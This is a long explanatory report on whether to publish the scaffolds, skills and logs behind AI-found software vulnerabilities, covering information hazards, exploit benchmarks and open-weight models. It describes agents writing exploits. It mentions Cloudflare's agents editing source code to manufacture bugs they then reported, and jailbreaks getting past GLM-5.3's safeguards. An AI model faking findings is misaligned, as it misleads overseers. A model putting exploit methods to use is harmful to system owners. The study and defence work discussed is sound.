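# Publishing the methods behind AI-found software vulnerabilities: who benefits and what developers hold back

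## What gets published when an AI system finds vulnerabilities, and why could it be hazardous?

A software vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone use a computer system in ways its owners meant to forbid, such as reading other people's files or taking over a server. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities so that somebody can fix them, while criminals and intelligence services, often searching the same code, look for them to break in. AI models have made finding vulnerabilities much cheaper. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, says it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026.

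People who use AI to find vulnerabilities often publish their methods in blog posts, papers and code repositories. Both maintainers and intruders can then try those methods on the maintainers' software. Whether publishing is wise depends a good deal on what is published. The options are easiest to see by following a single bug.

### One bug from discovery to write-up

Thousands of websites might use the same open-source library to make thumbnails from image files. If a programmer forgot years ago to check a length that the image file supplies, a file with a false length can make the library write past the end of its memory. This flaw is a vulnerability as defined by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. Its reference page *Vulnerability* defines the term as a condition that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. CERT/CC's *Phases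 of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides what happens next into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

Discovery begins when a company sets an AI agent to work on the library. An agent is a model that can act by running commands and reading the results. The code, tools and instructions that let it do this are its scaffold (often called a "harness"). Here, the scaffold puts a copy of the library on an isolated machine, prompts the model to look for a vulnerability and lets it experiment. The model finds the missing check and builds an image file that crashes the library.

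That file is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real. An exploit goes further and uses the vulnerability to make software do what an attacker wants, such as run the attacker's commands on the website's server. A proof of concept can be hard to turn into an exploit. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners, found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg. An attacker could use the flaw to crash the program, but the researchers think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

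For now the thumbnail bug is a zero-day, because the library's maintainers do not know about it and no fix exists. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings of "zero-day vulnerability". One covers any bug that becomes public before a fix is available, even if the vendor has known about it for months. The narrower sense used here is more useful for thinking about publication, because it marks the period when nobody is working on a fix.

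Next the company checks the finding and reports it privately to the maintainers, which is slower than discovery because people have to do much of the work. Anthropic's programme had produced 37,966 candidate findings by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629 of those.

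Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry convention as making a vulnerability public 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's own deadlines for reports made from 1 January 2027. The new target is 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes first. Full technical details generally come out 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

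When the maintainers of the thumbnail library release their patch, the bug becomes an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that many systems have not yet installed. Anyone can now compare the old code with the new and see which check was missing, so Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities, from which it picked 40 that looked exploitable, and then asked it to write a working exploit for each. More than half of the attempts succeeded. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, where a skilled researcher would once have needed days to weeks. If a publisher holds back the details for 30 days after a patch, a well-equipped attacker may therefore be able to work them out alone, though the delay still hinders everyone else.

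The write-up comes last. This post or paper explains how the company found the bug and what an attacker could do with it, but it may be incomplete. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the parties to a coordinated disclosure typically omit critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to build an exploit.

While a bug is secret, the finder can publish a hash commitment, a fingerprint of a confidential document that later proves the document existed in the same form on the date of publication. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the company's public ledger, which shows only the fingerprint and a date before the maintainer hears of a finding, and includes the project's name only after the disclosure period ends.

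### What there is to publish

A write-up of the thumbnail bug could describe only the bug. Many publications about AI-found vulnerabilities include more, and a publisher can release or withhold each layer of information separately.

The details of a bug cover where the flaw is, why it is there and what it allows. Carlini and colleagues give them in full for a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, down to the arithmetic that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. A working exploit is separate from these details. In the same post, they walk through two exploits for Linux bugs whose patches were more than a year old, but give no technical details of the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote for every major web browser, because those bugs were still unpatched.

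Developers also publish a general account of the method, which need not name any bug. The account for Mythos Preview takes a few paragraphs to describe how the staff spread many agents across a project's files and filtered the results. A reader who wants to repeat the work has to build the scaffold from this description.

Other publishers release the scaffold itself, including its prompts. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* presents an open-source framework in which a user writes a prompt template once and the software runs it on every component of a project, filling in the particulars each time. Skills are a lighter variant. A skill is a reusable package of instructions and reference material that an agent loads for one kind of task, and it works with whatever agent the user already has. Google's *Mantis Skills* covers a whole security review: modelling likely threats, searching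 for vulnerabilities, removing duplicates and false positives, reproducing crashes in a sealed environment, and producing a patch and a report. One step combines separate findings into multi-step exploit chains. Google calls the set a starting point and urges users to adapt it. Anthropic chose a gated release for comparable material, meaning that only vetted users get it. Since May 2026 it has offered its skills, a harness and a threat-modelling tool to qualifying customers' security teams on request.

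Full agent logs are the most complete layer. They record each file the agent opened, each guess it made, and each command it ran and its result, so a log of a successful run can contain the bug, the exploit and much of the method. Researchers disagree about releasing them. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, releases its harness and 13 app environments but withholds the agents' exploits and run logs, which would give an attacker a working exploit against the versions tested. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) releases even less, only anonymised outcomes and aggregate analyses, so outsiders cannot easily rerun the experiment. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), by contrast, releases its framework, raw logs and audit scripts.

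The last layer consists of figures on cost and success. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost Anthropic less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Such figures let a reader work out whether a search is worth paying for, even though they contain no technique.

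### Information hazards

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards by the form in which the information travels and by the kind of harm. The hazards discussed here are mainly enemy hazards, a kind of harm in which an adversary grows stronger by learning something. Classifying them by form is more useful because it separates the layers of what gets published.

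A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Bug details and working exploits also pose data hazards, as does scaffold code insofar as someone can download and run it.

An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. For example, a suitably prepared developer who hears that fission could drive a bomb may need no further guidance. If a general account of a search method is hazardous, it is an idea hazard. Bostrom adds that just showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. So merely announcing that a model has written exploits for every major browser carries some hazard, however carefully the company withholds the exploits.

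An attention hazard arises when someone points to a promising way to do harm, because this shortens an adversary's search through the countless possible ways. Figures on cost and success do this. Bostrom stresses that the risk remains even when the facts are already public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* offers a version of a common defence of publication, arguing that the capabilities already exist and that well-funded attackers could assemble most of the framework themselves. That may well be true, but publication could still make a difference, because an attacker who could have built a tool may never have thought it worth the trouble.

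Skills and logs fit best under template hazard, though the fit is imperfect. Bostrom has in mind implicit information, such as the way a successful firm organises its work, which a rival can imitate, or the conduct of a bad role model. A skill is explicit, but it passes on a way of working, an expert's sense of what to look at first and what to discard. A log records that way of working in action, including the dead ends. The label matters in practice because a publisher can reduce a data hazard by deleting the dangerous datum, such as the name of the unpatched project, but deleting that name from a log leaves the way of working intact.

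If a scaffold is an information hazard, someone should weigh the harms and benefits of publishing it, but the label alone doesn't justify secrecy. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious information hazards are, and he notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who sees someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He writes that "in many cases, the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms.

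### Why a method is unlike a bug

The weighing comes out differently for bugs and for methods, and the difference is mostly a matter of time.

The details of the thumbnail bug are most dangerous before the patch, when every website that uses the library is exposed. After the patch, they threaten only the sites that have not updated, and that number generally falls over time. Waiting to publish therefore reduces the danger, which is the reason for deadlines and delayed write-ups. But maintainers are slow, as the 629 known patches indicate, and users may not install a patch once it exists. CERT/CC also describes "forever day" vulnerabilities, which stay open indefinitely because the vendor has dropped the product or gone out of business, or because a system's operator decides never to install the fix. For those systems, the details remain dangerous until someone retires the machine.

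A method has no such decline, because the scaffold that found the thumbnail bug will run just as well on a document reader that nobody has examined. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) conclude that responsible disclosure is "practically infeasible" for agents built to attack systems in general. They argue that someone who writes an exploit for one target can contact the people responsible for it and hold the code back until they have patched, or even until users have installed the patch, but someone who builds a general agent has nobody to contact and no patch to wait for. They compare building such an agent to teaching students how to break into systems.

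A method can also become more productive after its release. The scaffold is ordinary code, so users can replace its model with a newer one, and the author cannot stop them. A scaffold that seems harmless because it barely works with current models may therefore become hazardous later. Happe and colleagues cite cochise, a prototype agent for penetration testing (the practice of breaking into a system to test its security), which reportedly improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Carlini and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

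But if the new model brought the improvement, the scaffold may matter little, and an attacker with that model might do nearly as well using one written in an afternoon. In that case, publishing the old scaffold gave attackers little help. Only experiments can show how much a published method adds to a capable model.

This durability also helps defenders, because a scaffold that a maintainer adopts after publication improves with each new model. The nature of methods is therefore not enough to settle whether they should be published. Two questions remain: whether publishing a method in practice benefits those who repair software or those who attack it, and how the companies and academics who hold such methods choose what to release when there is no patch to wait for.

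## How much of the capability lies in the published method rather than in the model?

A published scaffold helps readers only as much as it improves the models they can already use. Two companies that published their methods in 2026 tend toward opposite views of how much a scaffold adds. Anthropic described a very simple scaffold and gave most of the credit to its model. Cloudflare described an elaborate scaffold and treated the model as replaceable.

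### Two scaffolds

Anthropic's scaffold of April 2026 puts a project's source code and a running copy of the program in a container, cut off from the internet and other systems. The model ranks the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Many agents then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. Each agent is Mythos Preview running in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding assistant, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially tells it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, identifies a possible weakness, runs the program to test it and repeats the process until it reports either no bug or a bug with a proof of concept. A final agent checks whether each reported bug is real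 and interesting, and filters out valid bugs that would affect almost nobody.

The security expertise is in the model, and nothing in these stages teaches it how to find a bug. The ranking saves money, and giving each agent its own file stops hundreds of them from reporting the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a vulnerability that would let an attacker run code remotely, left it working overnight, and found a complete exploit in the morning. A competent programmer could probably rebuild the scaffold from its description within days.

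The scaffold can be this simple partly because Anthropic looked mostly for memory errors, like the missing length check in the thumbnail library. AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, so an agent can immediately check whether a suspected bug is real. All 112 of the Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real.

Cloudflare's code mixes Rust, Go, C, Lua, TypeScript and Python, and errors in a program's logic don't set off an alarm. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how its engineers began with a skill of about 450 lines that ran a whole audit in one session. After about an hour, the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, filled up and earlier findings were lost. If the session crashed, the audit had to start again. A session on one repository also couldn't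 check how other programs used that code. A single run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, mostly the simpler ones.

The engineers therefore gave each phase of the skill its own agent, added a database to store the results, and within about six weeks had a scaffold that could cover 128 repositories. It has eight stages:

1. Recon: three agents map the code and write down who might attack it and how.
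2. Hunt: each agent takes one class of attack and tries to break the code, compiling and running pieces of it.
3. Validate: ordinary software checks that the files cited in a finding exist, and then a separate agent tries to disprove the finding.
4. Gapfill: an agent creates new tasks for parts of the code that the hunt covered thinly.
5. Dedup: software and agents merge findings that share a root cause.
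6. Trace: an agent follows the flaw into other repositories that use the same code, and adds tasks there.
7. Feedback: an agent rewrites the prompts still in the queue in light of earlier failures.
8. Report: a script writes up the results.

A second system then removes more duplicates, checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in Cloudflare's live services, and drafts a fix for a human to review. This system runs on another company's model, or at least on a different one.

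Much of this machinery exists because agents produce plausible but worthless findings. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploits work, then reported the bugs they had created. An agent must now state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses, and its proof of concept must run against the unmodified code. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another scaffold brought the total to 13,841. The second system then removed duplicates and misfiled or low-risk reports, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on.

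### What Cloudflare's claim amounts to

In its post, Cloudflare writes that "the harness is the bit that lasts" and that the real value of the scaffold is in its prompts, which still contain the original skill's attack scenarios and bug classes almost unchanged.

The first claim is about durability, and it is plausible, since Cloudflare swaps models as better ones appear and rebuilding everything each time would be foolish. But a part can outlast the others without contributing most of the capability, and Cloudflare's own observations suggest that the model matters a good deal. Different models pointed at the same code each find a different share of the bugs. Models also differ in a useful behaviour, where an agent that comes across something outside its task starts a second agent to pursue it. Tasks started this way make up anything from almost none to about a fifth of the total, depending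 on the model.

The second claim needs a comparison with a plain coding agent, which the post does not include. Cloudflare reports that the share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40 to 11 per cent, and credits better information from the recon stage. That is good evidence that the scaffold reduces noise, but it does not show how many of the surviving bugs a plain coding agent would have found by itself. Cloudflare was also changing the system constantly. It has a commercial interest as well, since it now offers customers a vulnerability discovery service and points them to this pipeline as background.

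Some details in the post suggest that a simple scaffold can achieve a lot. Quality improved most when Cloudflare gave its hunting agents a sandbox where they could build and crash programs. Anthropic's agents could do this in their containers. Cloudflare's engineers also connected Semgrep, an established source-code scanner, but the agents never used it in a month of runs. Cloudflare advises newcomers to start with three stages (recon, hunt and validate) and a database. The stages correspond fairly closely to Anthropic's ranking, parallel agents and final check.

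The stages Cloudflare added later are the ones an intruder needs least. Judging whether a flaw is reachable in production draws on the company's internal wiki, tickets and configuration, which outsiders do not have. Writing patches is of no use to an intruder. Someone who wants one way into one system can also tolerate missing half the bugs. However, tracing a flaw through many dependent programs would help an attacker as much as anyone.

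### Keeping the scaffold and changing the model

Researchers can measure the model's share of the capability by keeping the scaffold fixed and swapping the model. Anthropic's Firefox experiment comes close to this. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits for flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In 29 further cases, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which is most of the way to an exploit.

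A broader test uses about a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz, a project that checks important software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Anthropic gives a model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into this code and grades the worst crash it causes, from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

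Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many minor crashes as the older model, but full takeovers rose from none to ten. It improved most at turning a flaw into an attack. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the improvement to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

A stricter comparison comes from ExploitBench, a test built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine together with the patch, so it only has to exploit the bug, not find it. Software then checks for 16 capabilities, from triggering the bug to running any code the attacker chooses. To run arbitrary code, the exploit must escape V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised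 web page to its own region of memory.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report results from running every model on the same scaffold. The scaffold allowed 300 turns and had two variants, one of which reminded the model to wrap up near the limit or to keep going if it stopped early. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities across both variants, while no other model achieved it on any vulnerability in either variant.

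The one exception on the public scoreboard is a model that reached code execution on 2 of the 41, and only with a proprietary scaffold. A scaffold can therefore add capability that a model lacks on its own, but a better model reached 21 with the shared scaffold.

A second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and a range of open-source projects. Each model runs on its developer's recommended scaffold, so only models from the same developer are cleanly comparable. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both ran on Claude Code, with two hours per task and many protective features switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Including attempts that got in through some other flaw raises the figures to 226 and 36. The gap was narrower in a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency.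 Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75 per cent more than the next-best Claude model.

Anthropic ran its own models in these tests and has a stake in the result, but the ExploitBench team verified the transcripts. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reached a similar conclusion. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit construction, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

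### Keeping the model and changing the scaffold

The opposite experiment is harder to find in the literature on AI hacking, because people who build a new scaffold usually run it on a newer model than earlier researchers used. If the score rises, nobody can tell whether the scaffold or the model was responsible. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) set out to separate the two effects for penetration testing in *Baselines Before Architecture*.

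The researchers used the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 small web applications, each with a built-in vulnerability and a hidden string called a flag. An agent solves a challenge if it breaks in and retrieves the flag. The researchers inserted new random flags before each run so that an agent could not succeed by remembering old ones. They gave the challenges to three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, none of which has components built for security work. They compared the best agent's score with the published scores of two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2. MAPTA divides the job among a coordinator, agents that work in sandboxes and a validator. PentestGPT V2 adds 38 tools, a memory, estimates of task difficulty, and a search through a tree of possible attacks.

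All three general agents ran first on the same model, GPT-5, with a limit of $0.75 per challenge. Codex solved 70 challenges on each of two passes. OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. With Codex chosen as the plain agent, the researchers define the contribution of a specialised system as

Δ = P − C,

where P is the system's published success rate and C is the average success rate of the plain agent on the closest matching model.

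| Model | Plain Codex, average of single passes | Plain Codex, solved in either of two passes | Specialised system | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | MAPTA, 76.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | no matched comparison | – |

The specialised systems do help, and MAPTA was also cheaper than plain Codex, at about $0.21 per challenge against $0.27. But running the plain agent twice closed the gap in both cases, and switching plain Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points. That put it slightly above the 91 per cent reported for PentestGPT V2 with Claude Opus 4.5. The spending limit also rose, from $0.75 to $5, but this explains only part of the gain, since GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of the 104 challenges for no more than $0.75 each.

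The scaffold also matters quite a lot. On the same GPT-5, Codex beat OpenCode by about 14 points and Pi by about 17, and both gaps are larger than anything the specialised systems added to Codex. OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5, which may account for some of Codex's lead. But the part of the scaffold that matters most here is the general loop of writing code, running it and reading the output, which anyone can already get from a free coding agent. The relevant figure for a decision about publication is therefore the 5 to 10 points that the specialised systems added.

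Dhakal and colleagues also tested two sets of security instructions they wrote for Codex, and both did worse than its default prompt. Codex solved 64 and 58 challenges in two passes with one set, and 60 and 68 with the other. Both sets also cost more to run than the default. This is some evidence against the idea that a scaffold's value is in its prompts, although two passes are too few to measure the difference precisely, and Cloudflare's prompts serve a different purpose.

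These results may not carry over very far to finding zero-days. An XBOW challenge is a small application that certainly contains a flaw, so an agent never has to search a million lines of code that may be sound, keep track of hundreds of investigations, or discard thousands of false reports. Cloudflare built its scaffold to solve those problems. The comparison also relies on scores from other teams' papers, obtained under different budgets, and about 40 of the challenges needed repairs before they would run. The results are a good reason to distrust large claims for specialised scaffolds in web penetration testing, but they are much weaker evidence about scaffolds for auditing large codebases.

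For that kind of work, the evidence for scaffolds comes mainly from demonstrations. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow that reproduced the OpenBSD bug, though with manual steering on that first run. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its agent system was already outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells that system, so readers would need to see the tests before relying on the claim.

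Capability also depends on money, whose effect is easy to mistake for that of the method or the model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that measures models by the length of the tasks they can handle, in hours of human work. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million, without any improvement to the model or its instructions. Cloudflare's repeated runs and the second passes on XBOW use the same effect. A scaffold that spreads a thousand agents over a project works partly by spending more money, so an attacker with a small budget gains less from reading about it.

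### When open-weight models catch up

Anthropic described its scaffold in April but limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, so the description was of modest use to anyone else. Others could have run the same stages with Opus 4.6 and found plenty of crashes, but they would hardly ever have got a working exploit. People can now follow the same description with newer models.

Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can download their parameters and run them. The developer cannot watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, and users can often train away its tendency to refuse. Restricting a closed model therefore keeps a published method from being useful to attackers only until open-weight models match the best closed ones.

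*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI compares the release dates of open-weight and closed models that perform about equally well. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, where GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on one 32-step network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

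Other estimates are similar. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. The Lyptus study put open models 5.7 months behind. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did not get as far.

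AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview. But Cheng and colleagues forecast in May that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 ranked behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview had been alone at the top of that benchmark in May. Z.ai at first gave access to selected security partners, but the weights were public by early September.

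Anthropic responded on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 exploit attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If the two models really are that close, the forecast of 6 to 12 months was too long, since a comparable model arrived in less than four.

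Some measurements show a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index, which means early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. A model could well match Mythos Preview at writing an exploit for a given bug and still trail it on a long intrusion. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out on 6 October that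 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release.

Even on the more cautious measurements, someone with a downloaded model can now do much more with the April description than they could in April. But Anthropic's scaffold is so plain that an attacker with GLM-5.3 and an ordinary coding agent would probably arrive at something similar unaided, so the description mainly saves them a little trial and error. A more specialised scaffold could save them more. On XBOW, plain Codex gained 12.5 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about four months apart, and another 12.5 by GPT-5.5, a little over four months later. At that rate, the 5 to 10 points from a specialised system equal roughly two to three months of model progress.

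This is a crude conversion from one benchmark of small web applications, but two or three months is a substantial part of a lag of four to seven months. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested, so it says it probably underestimates them slightly. A good published scaffold is one way for people using these models to get the rest of that performance.

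## Do defenders reproduce the methods that are published?

Defenders do use published work, but in most of the public cases they borrowed an idea or a target and wrote their own scaffold. Reports of defenders running another group's code on their own software are hard to find. A company that releases a complete scaffold therefore releases more than most of these defenders used.

### People who went looking for themselves

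Niels Provos came closest to a replication, in the account that APNIC published in August 2026. He had committed the code containing the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, in November 1998, so he wanted to know whether models on general sale could find it too. He built his own workflow on IronCurtain, his open-source framework for agents. An orchestrator agent reads a journal of the investigation, but never the source code, and decides which specialist agent to send next. Each specialist starts with an empty context window and catches up by reading files on disk, which avoids the problem that made Cloudflare break up its original skill.

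On the first attempt, Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but could not demonstrate it because the container could not run OpenBSD. Provos then switched to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and guided it manually, first to test a single function and then to crash a complete virtual machine.

This was an easier task than Anthropic's. Anthropic had published the details of the bug, so Provos knew the code contained one and could point the model at the right place, while Mythos Preview had to search the whole operating system. The replication shows that a cheaper model can recognise the flaw when given the relevant code.

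Provos's later runs are better evidence because nobody had told him where to look. The improved workflow found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects that had been tested for years. In one, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw without help, but establishing how serious it was took Opus 4.7 and a good deal of guidance from Provos. A run cost about $150 with Opus 4.6 and $30 with Sonnet 4.6. GLM 5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens but cost about as much as Sonnet. A smaller model he tried could not run the workflow at all, so he has not shown that a defender can do this on an ordinary workstation.

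These prices don't include the work of Provos, who has a doctorate in computer science and a long career in security. He says the improved workflow needed no steering, but he had to help it confirm one of its finds, in a media framework. He is withholding the projects' names while their maintainers work on fixes, so outsiders cannot yet check the results.

The security company Quarkslab decided against using existing systems to search for flaws in FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling a computer remotely. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) considers three options. Google's Big Sleep is an internal tool. OpenAI's Aardvark checks a repository as its developers change it, which is little help to an outsider auditing unfamiliar code. The systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge require a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs into the code under test, and the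 part of FreeRDP that interested Quarkslab had none.

Lair also objected more generally that a tool that decides everything by itself gives the researcher only a conclusion, and the researcher must then redo much of the work to find out whether it is true. Quarkslab's own scaffold maps the code, proposes lines of attack and writes proofs of concept, while a researcher checks each important step. It found two vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine to run code on a user's machine. Quarkslab learned from earlier systems that agents can do such work, and they gave it an idea of what it wanted to do differently, but it needed professional vulnerability researchers throughout.

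*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, used two free models to find a flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use, in six hours. The flaw lets an attacker use a logged-in administrator's browser to make unwanted changes. Otto reported it to an outside organisation, which confirmed it within 24 hours.

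Otto found his bug without following a published method. He got the idea from an OpenAI executive's talk about how easily people were finding bugs with AI. Gemini Flash 3.8 helped him choose a popular target that experts had not already searched thoroughly, then gave him instructions on what to install and what to search for, including terms he had never heard of. This was one success on a fairly easy target, and Otto doubts that the bug will become notorious. Still, if a free chatbot can supply the method, a beginner hardly needs a write-up. Attackers face the same low barrier, and Otto expects that thousands of people are discovering they can do what he did, including some who mean harm.

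### Free scaffolds and their users

Several large companies have released their scaffolds as well as describing them. Visa had early access to Mythos Preview as a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and used it with its own scaffold. Taneja and Kumaraswamy (2026), in *Visa Releases Its AI-Powered Cyber Defense System to Open Source*, say the company released the code so that other security teams could inspect it, adapt it and contribute improvements.

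Visa's white paper of June 2026 sets out the scaffold's nine stages in three groups. The first three stages map the code, model likely threats and plan the search. The next three look for vulnerabilities, apply the company's scope rules and try to refute each finding. The last three remove duplicates, write reports and pass them to the systems that developers use. The scaffold runs models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports a finding only when several independent lines of reasoning agree. Visa saw quality improve most when it gave the AI a threat model and facts about the business before the analysis began. Automated checking cut the time to validate many findings from 30–60 minutes of an expert's work to about 15 minutes unattended.

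Visa found weaknesses in older applications and libraries but no "material issues", because its other defences would have stopped an attacker from using the flaws that the model rated critical. This result is a poor guide to what the scaffold would do for a company with weaker defences or no access to Mythos Preview. Visa also has a commercial interest in the scaffold, since Visa (2026) announced new consulting services together with an August update that extended the scaffold to validated fixes.

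Capital One's *Announcing VulnHunter* says the bank released its tool because thousands of companies depend on the same open-source components, so no single organisation can secure them alone. The tool requires Claude Opus 4.8. The security vendor Hadrian released a version of its method a week after publicising a scan of a dozen open-source applications used by the Dutch government. Hadrian's *OpenHack* (2026) reports that the scan found hundreds of issues within hours, and that cheap models could find one of the most serious for a few cents a run. Hadrian sells penetration testing, so it may have a commercial interest in reporting a high count. The released version runs inside ordinary coding agents, so defenders need fairly little engineering to start using it.

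There are some weak signs that other defenders are interested in using these methods. Trendshift's *anthropics/defending-code-reference-harness* (2026) tracks a scaffold that Anthropic has put on GitHub, separately from the material it gives to vetted customers. By 4 December, Anthropic's scaffold had about 7,900 stars, which are bookmarks, and 696 forks, which are copies that users make under their own accounts. Visa's scaffold had about 3,100 stars and 574 forks. Somebody outside Anthropic had also clearly reused the code of Anthropic's scaffold, adapting it to work with Codex.

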